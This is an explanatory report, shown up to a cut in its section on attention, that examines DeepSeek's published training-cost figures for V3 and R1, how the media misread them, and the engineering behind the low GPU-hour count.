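# DeepSeek's disputed cost figures and what they showed about the gap to the AI frontier

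## DeepSeek and the six-million-dollar figure

DeepSeek, an artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou, China, develops large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and lets anyone download them. In December 2024 it released a model called V3 and reported that the computing for its training cost about $5.6 million. In January 2025 it released R1, a model built on V3 that, by DeepSeek's account, matched o1, a model from the American company OpenAI, at mathematics, programming and reasoning. A week later, the American chipmaker Nvidia lost $593 billion of market value in one day.

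Newspapers rounded the figure to "under six million dollars". It covered only one computing expense, but some people soon took it for the cost of R1, some for everything DeepSeek had spent, and some for proof that the United States had lost its lead in AI. People have argued ever since about what the number covers and what can be concluded from it.

### A hedge fund's research company

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, studied AI at Zhejiang University and made his money in quantitative trading, where computer models pick the trades. He set up the hedge fund High-Flyer in 2015. According to Yu Lili's interview with Liang, *The Madness of High-Flyer* (于丽丽, 2023), by 2021 the fund managed 100 billion yuan and was buying about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, a number very few Chinese companies could match. In May 2023 High-Flyer moved its language model work into a separate organisation called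 DeepSeek. Liang said his goal was artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at a human level, and he planned few products, none of them for finance.

Liang told Yu that High-Flyer had an adequate research budget, and that the venture capitalists he had met wanted saleable products and an early exit. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, says that few outside investors were interested because DeepSeek had no business model. High-Flyer therefore paid for everything, and the two companies went on sharing staff and chips. In a second interview, in July 2024, Liang said that the problem was the American embargo on high-end chips and had never been money.

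Ma (2025), in *Meet the hedge fund manager who founded DeepSeek*, introduced the company to *Fortune* readers as a startup that "began as a hobby". Patel and colleagues flatly reject the "side project" label, and the later funding fits their view better. DeepSeek raised about 7 billion dollars in June 2026 in its first round with outside investors, as Dina (2026) reported in *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*. Liang himself put in 20 billion of the roughly 50 billion yuan. The company raised about 15 billion dollars more in October, according to Gonzalez (2026), in *China's AI leader DeepSeek raises $15B*, which brought the total to about 22 billion dollars in a little over four months.

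Liang said in 2023 that reproducing a known model from published papers is cheap because it takes only a few attempts. Research costs more, he said, because it requires all kinds of experiments and comparisons, which need more computing and better people. The cost figure DeepSeek published for V3 nineteen months later did not include those experiments.

### What goes into a training run

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a computer adjusts until the model predicts text well. The model processes text as tokens, which are often just parts of words. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them, called the active parameters, for each token. In this design, called a mixture of experts, the model contains many small sub-networks and sends each token through a few of them.

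Training has two main stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a general collection, which for V3 was 14.8 trillion tokens. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. Usually, the model first learns to imitate example answers and then goes through reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's own answers and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring ones more likely.

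R1 is V3 with much more post-training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the method. The researchers gave the pre-trained V3 problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics, programming and logic. The model wrote 16 attempts at each problem, which were scored by simple rules, such as whether the final number matched or the program passed its tests. In a first version, R1-Zero, the success rate on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school pupils, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The answers also grew much longer as the model began to check its steps and try other approaches. R1-Zero tended to mix English and Chinese in its reasoning, so the researchers added example data and further rounds of training to make the released R1 readable. Models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer are called reasoning models. OpenAI had announced the first well-known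 one, o1, only in September 2024.

Two units measure the computing used in training. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and a run's total FLOP measures the work done, whatever chips did it. By a common rule of thumb, training needs about six operations per active parameter per token, which puts V3's pre-training at roughly 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A GPU-hour is one AI chip used for one hour, so the number of GPU-hours a run needs also depends on how fast the chips are and how busy they are kept. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips, or about 49,000 GPU-hours a day. The whole run took 2.788 million GPU-hours, which would cost 5.576 million dollars at an assumed rent of 2 dollars each. DeepSeek did not pay a bill for this amount, since it mostly runs its own data centres, as Patel and colleagues point out.

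The chips were Nvidia H800s, which belong to the Hopper generation, whose standard model is the H100. US export rules limit which AI chips Nvidia may sell to China, so Nvidia designed versions that complied. The H800 calculates as fast as the H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly, which is a handicap when 2,048 of them must work on one model. The US government then tightened the rules. By January 2025, Patel and colleagues write, Chinese developers could buy only a third version, the H20. To many people, a strong model trained on H800s therefore looked like a failure of the export rules as well as a bargain.

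DeepSeek also released both models with open weights, meaning that it published their parameters. Anyone with enough hardware can run the models, alter them or build products on them. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that V3 came with DeepSeek's own licence, which allowed commercial use but ruled out military applications. R1 came with the MIT licence, a standard software licence with almost no conditions. Outsiders could use the weights to test what the models could do, but not to find out what DeepSeek had spent.

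### A month between the number and the crash

DeepSeek announced V3 on 26 December 2024. In the announcement, DeepSeek (2024) advertised the model's speed, size and low price to users, but did not mention the training cost. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives the GPU-hours in its abstract and the dollar cost a few pages later, in a table and a paragraph of the introduction. That paragraph ends with a warning that the figure leaves out earlier research and experiments.

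Specialists noticed V3. *DeepSeek Ups the Open Weights Ante*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, presented the model as an advance in performance and cost efficiency. It reported that V3 led on five of seven coding tests, though o1 beat it on one of the five. DeepSeek was also already known in China, where its previous model, V2, had started a price war in May 2024. The wider American public paid no attention, which annoyed Patel and colleagues, whose firm had been writing about DeepSeek for months.

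R1 followed on 20 January 2025. DeepSeek (2025) claimed performance "on par with OpenAI-o1", published the weights and offered the model free on its website. Even then the markets did not react at once. Two days after the release, American AI shares rose sharply on President Trump's announcement of Stargate, a private plan to invest 500 billion dollars in AI infrastructure. Over the following weekend, talk spread that DeepSeek's latest model was cheap and ran on less advanced chips, and investors began to question the valuations of companies like Nvidia (Fortune, 2025). By Monday DeepSeek's free assistant had passed ChatGPT in downloads from Apple's app store.

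On Monday 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell by just under 17%. The company lost 593 billion dollars in market value, the largest one-day loss any Wall Street company had suffered and more than double the previous record, which Nvidia had set the September before, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss*. The Nasdaq index fell 3.1%, and an index of semiconductor companies fell 9.2%, its worst day since March 2020. Microsoft, which had backed OpenAI, fell only 2.1%. Constellation Energy fell more than 19% and Vistra more than 27%, because investors had expected both electricity companies to power new data centres, as The Nightly's *DeepSeek* reported.

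The cost of V3 had already been public for 32 days by then. Since its publication, DeepSeek had released a second model that could be compared with a famous American rival, and many people now had it on their phones.

### Three claims in one headline

Coverage of the crash paired R1's quality with V3's cost and got details wrong. SiliconANGLE's *Tech stocks tank as Chinese startup DeepSeek stuns AI world* (2025) gave 5.6 million dollars as the reported cost of training R1. That figure was for V3, and the paper released with R1 in January gave no computing figure. The Nightly repeated a claim that DeepSeek had developed its December model in two months for under six million dollars. The pre-training computation ran for about two months, but developing the model took longer. Campus Technology's *Chinese Startup DeepSeek Disrupts AI Market* (2025) named the right model but gave the wrong launch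 date. It then contrasted the model's cost with "the billions invested by rivals such as OpenAI and Alphabet in AI development", which compares one training run with the AI spending of whole companies.

From there it was a short step to larger conclusions. Perhaps AI did not need so much capital, computing and power after all, ran one line of thought in the BBC's *China's DeepSeek AI shakes industry and dents America's swagger*. Fortune wrote of questions over America's technological dominance. Readers of a headline about the six-million-dollar model were by now being asked to accept three different claims:

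1. The training run that produced V3 cost less than 6 million dollars.
2. DeepSeek, as a company, did cheaply what had cost American companies billions.
3. The American lead in AI had therefore gone.

Only the claim about the training run appears in DeepSeek's technical report, which says the figure excludes the cost of earlier research and experiments. This claim is also the easiest to check, because the report gives the size of the model, the amount of training text, the type of chip and the number of chip-hours.

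The claim about the company depends instead on what DeepSeek spent on chips, staff, failed experiments and earlier models. Patel and colleagues call the headline figure wrong because it leaves out these costs, and compare it to quoting one item from a product's bill of materials as the cost of the product. They offer a fairer comparison with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from the American company Anthropic that DeepSeek used as a yardstick for V3 and that cost tens of millions of dollars to train. By that comparison, V3's training run was between a few times and nearly twenty times cheaper. Comparing $5.6 million with "billions" gives a factor of at least several hundred, but most of that difference arises because the two figures cover different things.

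The claim about the American lead does not follow even if both of the others are true. A company can be cheap and still be behind, and may be cheap partly because it is behind, since others can usually repeat a result for less money once someone has shown it is possible. Liang still thought China was behind in 2024. In his July interview with Yu, he estimated that Chinese developers needed about four times as much computing as the best foreign ones for the same result. He attributed half of this handicap to model design and training methods and half to less efficient use of data. V3 and R1 may have closed much of that gap in efficiency, but whether they closed the gap in ability depends on which models were available when. V3's report compares it with GPT-4o, which OpenAI had first released in May 2024, and by the time R1 matched o1, OpenAI had already shown results from a stronger successor,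 o3.

DeepSeek encouraged the comparison with its American rivals, and the comparison was largely fair on the tests it published. But it never wrote that catching up with them cost six million dollars. This report tests the three claims in turn, starting with the arithmetic behind the $5.576 million figure.

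## How the training costs of V3 and R1 were calculated

A table near the front of the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* splits the GPU-hours behind the $5.576 million between three stages of training:

| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Context extension | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

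Pre-training accounts for more than 95% of the cost. DeepSeek reports that its 2,048 chips processed each trillion tokens in 3.7 days, or 180,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, 14.8 trillion tokens take 2.664 million GPU-hours, or about 54 days. The total includes no allowance for repeated work. DeepSeek says it needed none because it never had to go back to an earlier saved version of the model and retrain from there.

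Context extension prepares a model for long documents. In pre-training, V3 had worked on passages of at most about 4,000 tokens. DeepSeek then trained it for 1,000 steps (rounds of adjustments to the weights) on passages of up to 32,000 tokens and for another 1,000 on passages of up to 128,000. These 2,000 steps covered about 126 billion tokens, less than 1% as many as pre-training, but took about five times as many GPU-hours per token. A large increase is to be expected, because the model relates each token to all the earlier ones in the passage, and a long passage has many more of them.

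The 5,000 hours of post-training are remarkably few. The whole cluster would have finished them in two and a half hours.

DeepSeek notes below the table that its figures exclude "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". In an ablation experiment, researchers train a model with and without one component to see what the component contributes. The same report describes several. In one, DeepSeek trained two models of 229 billion parameters on 540 billion tokens each, one with a change to the training method and one without. The table also excludes the price of the chips. Patel and colleagues put DeepSeek's hardware spending over the company's history at well above $500 million.

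At $1.50 an hour instead of the assumed $2, the total would be about $4.2 million, and at $3 it would be about $8.4 million. Ordinary differences in rental price would therefore not raise the total to tens of millions of dollars. An error that large would have to be in the number of GPU-hours.

### Testing the hours against the size of the job

In January 2025 many people did dispute them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, compared the hours with the amount of arithmetic that a model like V3 requires. The calculation has three steps:

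1. By the rule of six operations per active parameter and token, pre-training took 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The model's prediction accounts for two of the six operations, and working out how to correct it for the other four.
2. The 2.664 million GPU-hours of pre-training contain 9.6 billion seconds of chip time. Each chip must therefore have averaged about 343 trillion operations per second.
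3. Epoch AI took the peak speed of the chip to be 1,500 trillion operations per second. The run's utilisation, the share of that peak which it actually used, was then about 23%.

The GPU-hours DeepSeek reported imply a utilisation of 23%, which is easy to believe. If it had reported too few hours, the utilisation would come out too high. A figure of 500,000 GPU-hours, for example, would require each chip to run at about 120% of its peak speed, which is impossible.

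Epoch AI wrote that the real mystery was "not why it was so cheap but why it was so expensive". If DeepSeek had run its chips at 40% of that peak, the same pre-training would have cost about $3 million. Epoch AI attributed the extra cost to the difficulty of training mixture-of-experts models efficiently, since their chips have to exchange so much data.

How poor 23% is depends on which peak speed the run is compared with. An H800 can calculate about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with more precise 16-bit numbers. DeepSeek did most of V3's multiplications in 8 bits, so Epoch AI compared the run with the 8-bit peak. But DeepSeek kept some parts of the model at higher precision, including attention, the mechanism that relates tokens to one another, and those parts could not have reached the 8-bit speed. The same run reached about 35% of the 16-bit peak of 989 trillion operations per second.

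Five months after releasing V3, DeepSeek published its own measurements of training speed in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025). The paper compared two ways of wiring the cluster's network and found practically no difference in speed. With either one, the 2,048 chips processed about 273 billion tokens a day. At that rate, training on 14.8 trillion tokens takes 54 days and 2.667 million GPU-hours, within about 0.1% of the figure in the V3 table.

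Zhao and colleagues give the utilisation as 38.9% or 43.7% of the 16-bit peak, somewhat more than 35%, because they count more operations. The rule of six operations leaves out the work of comparing tokens with one another. Including that work raises the total for V3 from 222 billion operations per token to about 250 billion. The higher of DeepSeek's two percentages also includes comparisons between a token and the ones that come after it, although the model does not use those when it predicts text.

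The speeds in the same paper also suggest a small correction to Epoch AI's figure. Epoch AI assumed that DeepSeek owned the slower, plug-in card version of the H800. DeepSeek's percentages imply a faster version, with a 16-bit peak of about 989 trillion operations per second and therefore an 8-bit peak of nearly 2,000 trillion. That lowers the first estimate from 23% to 17%.

| Operations counted | Peak speed, in trillions of operations per second | Utilisation |
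|---|---|---|
| Six per active parameter and token | 1,500 (8-bit, Epoch AI's assumption) | 23% |
| Six per active parameter and token | 1,980 (8-bit, implied by DeepSeek's figures) | 17% |
| Six per active parameter and token | 989 (16-bit) | 35% |
| The same, plus attention to earlier tokens | 989 (16-bit) | 39% |
| The same, plus attention to all tokens | 989 (16-bit) | 44% |

All five percentages describe the same run, so a utilisation figure means little without knowing how it was calculated. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also counts six operations per active parameter and divides by the 16-bit peak. It reports 21% utilisation on Nvidia's much newer B300 chips during steady training, and 18% when the slow periods after restarts are included. The comparable figure for V3 is 35%. Faster chips are harder to keep busy, so the gap is not a direct measure of engineering skill, but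 it does make "expensive" seem a harsh description of V3's run. DeepSeek used only a modest share of its chips' theoretical 8-bit capacity, but it used them well by the 16-bit measure.

Some people also doubted the figure because V3 seemed too good for so little computing. Meta's Llama 3 70B took about twice as much computing to train, yet V3 clearly beats it on benchmarks. Epoch AI attributed this to progress in model design, since Llama 3 lacks several of V3's main innovations, and perhaps to better data. On this view, V3's quality is no reason to suspect hidden GPU-hours.

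### What outsiders have to take on trust

The calculation uses three numbers from DeepSeek. Outsiders can properly check only the parameter count, because DeepSeek published V3's weights. Epoch AI did this from the model's configuration file. V3 has 58 layers with 256 expert sub-networks each, and every expert contains three blocks of 2,048 × 7,168 numbers. Multiplying these figures gives about 650 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters. For each token, each of these layers uses eight of its 256 experts and one more that is always active. These nine experts per layer account for about 23 billion parameters, and the other parts of the model that process every token bring the total close to 37 billion.

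Outsiders cannot tell from the weights how much text DeepSeek used for training. Epoch AI assumed DeepSeek's figure of 14.8 trillion tokens was correct because it is reasonable for a model of this size. Outsiders also cannot see the cluster's logs, so they have to rely on DeepSeek's figure for GPU-hours.

This limits what the utilisation check can prove. If DeepSeek had trained on twice as many tokens for twice as many hours, the utilisation would be the same but the true cost would be about $11 million. The dates do not rule out this longer run, which would have taken nearly four months. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, V3's training text runs to July 2024, and DeepSeek released the model at the end of December, which would have left just enough time.

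A small understatement is therefore possible, but a large one is much less plausible. The Chinese company Alibaba trained its Qwen2.5 model on 18 trillion tokens of text. If V3 had used as many, its pre-training would have cost about $6.5 million. To bring the cost to $50 million at the same utilisation, DeepSeek would have needed about 140 trillion tokens, nearly eight times as many as Qwen2.5. Alternatively, the cost could have reached $50 million if the chips ran at under 4% of their 16-bit peak. But a company that wasted nine tenths of its computing power could hardly have published such detailed and consistent measurements of how it made its training efficient.

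Epoch AI found no evidence of under-reporting, and the later figures from Zhao and colleagues are consistent with this, though they also come from DeepSeek. An abandoned first attempt at V3 would be easier to hide than extra tokens, because DeepSeek could have counted it as earlier research and no calculation from the size of the finished model would reveal it.

### R1's share of the bill

DeepSeek gave no cost for R1 when it released the model in January 2025, so Epoch AI estimated one. The main expense was reinforcement learning. To find its size, Epoch AI multiplied the number of steps by the problems per step, the answers per problem, the tokens per answer, the active parameters and the operations per parameter:

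8,000 × 1,024 × 64 × 4,000 × 37 billion × 8 ≈ 6 × 10²³ FLOP

The last factor is eight because writing an answer takes about four operations per parameter and learning from it takes another four. Writing takes twice the usual number of operations because V3's attention mechanism requires a lot of computation on long answers.

If the chips were used as fully as in pre-training, this work would cost about $1 million. As a cross-check, Epoch AI priced the two trillion tokens of answers at what DeepSeek charged its users, which gave $2.2 million at the normal price and $600,000 at the discounted price of the time. Epoch AI took the number of steps and the length of the answers from charts in DeepSeek's paper, but guessed the numbers of problems and answers from the company's earlier work. A later round of reinforcement learning might have doubled the cost, and fewer problems per step might have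 halved it. Epoch AI kept $1 million as its estimate for everything that turned V3 into R1, and thought it as likely to be too high as too low.

It was too high. On 17 September 2025 the journal *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper, by Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), under the title *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. With it came the exchanges with the referees, in which DeepSeek denied having copied reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, and a long supplement. The main text has no cost figure and refers the reader to the supplement. DeepSeek also added the table to the expanded version of its own paper:

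| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Training R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating example answers | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Training R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the first version, on 512 H800s for about 198 hours, then trained R1 itself on the same number of chips for about 80 hours. For both models, multiplying chips by hours gives the GPU-hours in the table. The paper writes the number of chips as "64*8", and some reports have dropped the asterisk and printed 648. With 648 chips, 198 hours would come to 128,000 GPU-hours instead of 101,000. The table's middle line covers generating the roughly 800,000 example answers that R1 learned to imitate between its rounds of reinforcement learning.

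The table covers only hours on H800s. DeepSeek first tried its method on a smaller model of 30 billion parameters, using Nvidia's older A100 chips, and did not report the hours for that work. The table also leaves out the work of the people who rewrote and checked example answers.

The full paper shows where Epoch AI's estimate went wrong. Epoch AI had assumed 65,536 answers per step, whereas DeepSeek generated 16 answers to each of 32 problems, or 512. Over 10,400 steps that makes 5.3 million answers, about a hundredth of the number in Epoch AI's calculation. Yet R1-Zero still cost about a fifth of what Epoch AI had estimated for the same phase. The chips must therefore have been far less busy than in pre-training, probably running at no more than a few per cent of their peak speed. Epoch AI had considered such low utilisation and dismissed it as unrealistic.

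There is a good reason for this, which also makes the 198 hours plausible. A language model writes its answers one token at a time, and a round of training has to wait for the slowest answers. DeepSeek had the model write 8,192 answers in each round and then divided them over 16 steps, so the 10,400 steps made up 650 rounds of about 18 minutes each. DeepSeek served R1 to its users at around 50 tokens per second. At that speed, an answer of 32,768 tokens, the maximum length for most of the run, takes 11 minutes. The remaining minutes would have to cover the learning itself, the checking of answers and, towards the end, answers that could be twice as long.

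Epoch AI had estimated that the reinforcement learning took seven to eight days, which was close to the just over eight days that R1-Zero took. The match was a coincidence, because Epoch AI had assumed that DeepSeek used all 2,048 chips, and it used a quarter of them.

### R1 did not cost $294,000

Like the earlier figure, the new one was soon reported as if it were the full cost of training. Gizmodo's *We Finally Know How Much It Cost to Train China's Astonishing DeepSeek Model* presented $294,000 and 512 chips as "what it took" to train R1. A Reuters report carried by CTV News gave the same figure without mentioning V3's cost, then quoted Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who had said in 2023 that training a foundation model had cost his company "much more" than $100 million.

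Altman was talking about the cost of making a model from the ground up, whereas DeepSeek's $294,000 paid for additional training of a model it already had. R1 needed V3's pre-training and also its context extension, since its answers could run to tens of thousands of tokens. The two tables add up to about 2.9 million GPU-hours, or $5.9 million, of which R1's additional training accounts for 5%. DeepSeek looks 340 times cheaper when only the $294,000 is compared with Altman's $100 million, but 17 times cheaper when V3 is included. Even the second comparison is imprecise, because DeepSeek's figure is only a rental calculation and Altman never specified what his covered.

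Other reporters were more careful. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, reprinted from *Nature*'s news pages, explained that the $294,000 came on top of about $6 million for the base model, though its subtitle still said the company made "the market-shaking LLM for $300,000". The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* also noted that the figure excluded V3, and said estimates for V3 ranged from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars. Unless DeepSeek's token count or GPU-hours are wildly wrong, estimates that high must cover more than the final training run, such as research, staff or chip purchases.

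The development of V3 and R1 overlapped, which even the $5.9 million sum does not reflect. The finished V3, which the public could chat with from December 2024, had already learned from an R1-series model. DeepSeek collected 1.5 million example conversations for V3's post-training, and produced those on mathematics, programming and logic with the help of what it calls an internal DeepSeek-R1 model. That model's answers were accurate but long and badly formatted, so DeepSeek trained specialist models to combine its accuracy with a more concise style, and kept their best answers.

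When DeepSeek trained its previous model, V2.5, on examples like these, its score on a set of 500 mathematics problems rose from 74.6% to 83.2%, and its score on a programming test rose from 31.1% to 37.4%. DeepSeek then built the released R1 from V3 as it stood before post-training, and reused some of V3's example answers on subjects other than reasoning.

V3's post-training could cost as little as $10,000 partly because much of the work had gone into the models that wrote the training examples. DeepSeek has not said how many GPU-hours the internal R1 model and the specialist models took, or whether either table includes those hours.

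## The engineering that made the training run cheap

The number of GPU-hours in a pre-training run depends on how many tokens the model processes, how much arithmetic each token takes, and how much arithmetic each chip does in an hour. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, a normal amount for a model like it, but reduced the arithmetic by using only a small part of the very large model for each token. That design tends to leave chips waiting for data, and much of DeepSeek's other engineering went into keeping them busy.

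### Using 37 of 671 billion parameters

In an ordinary, or dense, model, every token passes through nearly all the parameters. In 58 of V3's 61 layers, a token passes through only eight of 256 experts, plus a shared expert that processes every token. The layer scores each of the 256 on how well it suits the token and uses the scores to select the eight. It then adds up their outputs, giving more weight to experts with higher scores.

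Zhao and colleagues compare the number of operations each model needs per training token. V3 needs 250 billion, Alibaba's dense Qwen2.5 72B needs 394 billion even though it is one ninth the size of V3, and Meta's dense Llama 3.1 405B needs 2,448 billion.

The fair way to judge the saving from V3's mixture-of-experts design is to compare it with a dense model of similar ability. Dividing V3's 671 billion parameters by its 37 billion active ones gives an 18-fold saving, but this is probably too high, because a mixture of experts is usually weaker than a dense model with the same total number of parameters. Llama 3.1 405B, from July 2024, is the obvious dense model to use. In DeepSeek's tests for the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, the pre-trained V3 scored 87.1 against Llama's 84.4 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and 61.6 against 49.0 on a set of competition mathematics problems. Llama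 was ahead on a few tests, including reading comprehension.

Meta reported 30.84 million GPU-hours for Llama 3.1 405B, which would cost about $62 million at DeepSeek's assumed rent of $2 an hour. V3 took 2.79 million, about one eleventh as many. It also uses about one eleventh as many parameters for each token, 37 billion compared with 405 billion. Meta trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, only 5% more than DeepSeek, and its H100 chips calculate as fast as DeepSeek's H800s. Sparsity, meaning the use of only some parameters for each token, therefore accounts for nearly all of the gap in GPU-hours.

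Meta could also have used a mixture of experts, but it chose a dense model because dense models are easier to train stably. The 11-fold gap therefore partly reflects a saving that Meta knew about and chose not to pursue.

Sparsity reduces arithmetic but not memory, because any token may be routed to any expert. At one byte per parameter, V3's weights take up 671 gigabytes, more than the 640 gigabytes of memory in a server with eight H800s. DeepSeek's setup for serving V3 uses at least 32 chips to process prompts and 320 to generate answers. The company concedes that this could be a burden for small teams.

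### Moving data between experts

During training, DeepSeek spread the experts of each layer over 64 chips in eight servers, so most of the experts a token needs are on other chips. In each of the 58 layers with experts, the token's current representation, a list of 7,168 numbers, has to travel to those chips and the results have to travel back. Chips in the same server exchange data at 160 gigabytes per second, but the network between servers carries only 50.

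Epoch AI estimated how long this traffic could take if every token went to eight experts as 16-bit numbers, always over the slower network. The outward trip alone would take 11 days and 7 hours across the whole of pre-training. The results must also return, and training needs a second, backward pass through the model to work out how to correct the weights. Epoch AI wrote that, with all of this included, communication could easily take longer than the 55 days of the run.

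DeepSeek's setup sent less data over the network than Epoch AI assumed. It sent tokens out as 8-bit numbers, which halved the traffic. It also limited each token to at most four servers, where faster connections passed it on to the right chips. That halved the traffic between servers again, so sending the tokens out would take less than three days in total. Results returned as 16-bit numbers, which takes twice as long, and the backward pass repeated both transfers. Communication would therefore take about 17 days if the network always ran at full speed. It probably took longer, since DeepSeek puts the ratio of computation to communication at about 1:1.

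DeepSeek used a scheduling method called DualPipe to overlap most of this time with calculation. The model's 61 layers were too large for one group of chips, so DeepSeek split them into 16 stages, each on a different group. DualPipe feeds small batches of text through the stages from both ends. Each chip can then pair the forward pass of one batch with the backward pass of another, and calculate on one while the other's data is travelling between chips.

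An assembly line also has idle stations at the start and end of each training step, and DeepSeek gives formulas for this idle time. If a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass, half of it is spent computing the corrections to the weights, and running the two passes together takes as long as running them in turn, then a chip in a 16-stage line idles for the time of 45 forward passes through one stage under a standard schedule, 15 under a better one from 2023 and 14 under DualPipe. DualPipe therefore barely reduces idle time compared with the 2023 schedule, and its main advantage is that it overlaps communication with computation.

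DualPipe's drawback is that it has to keep two copies of the model's parameters. Communication also occupied 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip, or 15%, so those units could not do arithmetic. DeepSeek asked chipmakers to build separate hardware for communication.

### What 8-bit arithmetic was worth

Using 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones doubles the chips' peak speed and halves the memory the numbers take up, but 8 bits can represent only 256 different values. A program therefore has to scale each group of numbers to fit the available range, and scaling to fit one unusually large number can shrink the others in its group towards zero.

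DeepSeek used a separate scale for each group of 128 numbers passing between layers and each 128 × 128 block of weights, so that an outlier could reduce precision only within its own group. H800 chips also keep only about 14 bits of precision when adding up 8-bit products. In DeepSeek's test with sums of 4,096 products, the error reached nearly 2%, so DeepSeek moved the running total into 32-bit arithmetic after every 128 products.

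DeepSeek tested 8-bit training on two smaller models, each trained on about a trillion tokens. Their loss, the prediction error that training reduces, stayed within 0.25% of that of 16-bit versions, which is good evidence that the lower precision did little harm. However, DeepSeek reports only a theoretical doubling of speed.

DeepSeek's earlier models allow a rough estimate of the real gain. The DeepSeek-V2 paper of May 2024 gives the GPU-hours per trillion tokens for V2 and for the older, dense DeepSeek 67B. V2 was a mixture of experts trained without 8-bit arithmetic. The last column below uses the rule of six operations per active parameter per token.

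| Model | Active parameters | GPU-hours per trillion tokens | Operations per chip per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 67B (dense) | 67 billion | 300,600 | 371 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 21 billion | 172,800 | 203 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 180,000 | 343 trillion |
| Llama 3.1 405B (dense) | 405 billion | 1,977,000 | 341 trillion |

V2 had 69% fewer active parameters than the 67B model but needed only 42.5% fewer GPU-hours per trillion tokens, because each chip did little more than half as much arithmetic per second. Communication between experts is the most likely reason. DeepSeek recovered most of that speed with V3, which has 76% more active parameters than V2 but took only 4% more GPU-hours per trillion tokens.

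Arithmetic per chip rose 69% from V2 to V3, or about 55% including attention. At V2's speed, V3's pre-training would have cost between $8 million and $9 million instead of $5.3 million. The saving came from 8-bit arithmetic, DualPipe and the economical routing together, and perhaps also from V3's size, since larger models tend to keep chips busier. DeepSeek's figures are not enough to separate these effects.

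Meta trained Llama in 16 bits, without having to move tokens between experts, and got almost exactly as much arithmetic out of each chip as DeepSeek did. In theory, 8-bit arithmetic gave DeepSeek a twofold advantage, but communication and the parts left at higher precision, such as attention, offset it. Without 8-bit arithmetic, though, V3 would have lost some of the benefit of its sparsity.

### Getting a better model from the same hours

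Two of V3's methods did little to shorten the run but were meant to make the model better for the same computing.

The first concerns load balancing. If the model sends most tokens to a few experts, the chips that hold them become a bottleneck and the other experts learn little. Developers usually address this by adding a penalty for uneven loads to the training loss. A strong penalty balances the load but makes the model's predictions worse, because training then has two aims.

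DeepSeek instead gave each expert a bias, an adjustable number added to the expert's score. After every training step, it lowered the bias of overloaded experts and raised the bias of underused ones by 0.001. The bias affects only which eight experts a layer uses, not how much weight their outputs get. DeepSeek also kept a very small penalty to prevent extreme imbalance within a single passage.

The other method is multi-token prediction. DeepSeek trained V3 to predict the next token at each position in a text and, through one extra layer, the token after that. This is meant to let the model learn more from each position. The extra layer adds a few per cent to the computation needed for training, and DeepSeek can discard it afterwards.

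DeepSeek ran an ablation of each method on models with about 229 billion parameters. It trained the models in the load-balancing ablation on 578 billion tokens, slightly more than the others.

| Test | Penalty | Bias | One token ahead | Two tokens ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 40.2 | 46.3 | 44.5 | 53.7 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 70.7 | 74.5 | 72.3 | 74.0 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 37.2 | 39.6 | 38.6 | 39.8 |
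| MMLU (general knowledge) | 68.3 | 67.2 | 67.5 | 66.6 |
| Error in predicting text (lower is better) | 0.656 | 0.652 | 0.658 | 0.657 |

HumanEval, a programming test, has only 164 problems, so the 9.2-point gain from multi-token prediction amounts to 15 more problems solved. On MMLU, which has thousands of questions, models trained with either method scored slightly lower. Multi-token prediction hardly changed the model's ability to predict ordinary text. Smaller models, with 16 billion parameters, also improved on most tests with either method. The benefits are probably real, but modest and uneven.

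A further experiment suggests that the bias helped because it loosened the balance requirement, leaving experts free to specialise in particular kinds of text. In models with a billion parameters, the usual penalty, which requires balance within every passage, gave a loss of 2.258. The bias lowered the loss to 2.253, and so did a penalty that required balance only across a whole batch of passages.

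Multi-token prediction also speeds up the model once it is in service. V3 can predict two tokens at a time and then check the second, which is right 85% to 90% of the time. This lets it generate text about 1.8 times as fast.

### Why latent attention matters more for serving

Attention relates a new token to the earlier ones by using two lists of numbers for each earlier token, a key and a value, in every layer. While writing an answer, a model stores these lists in memory, in the key-value cache, so that it does not have to recompute them for each new token. With long texts and many users, the cache can fill the chips' memory and limit how many people a company can serve at once.

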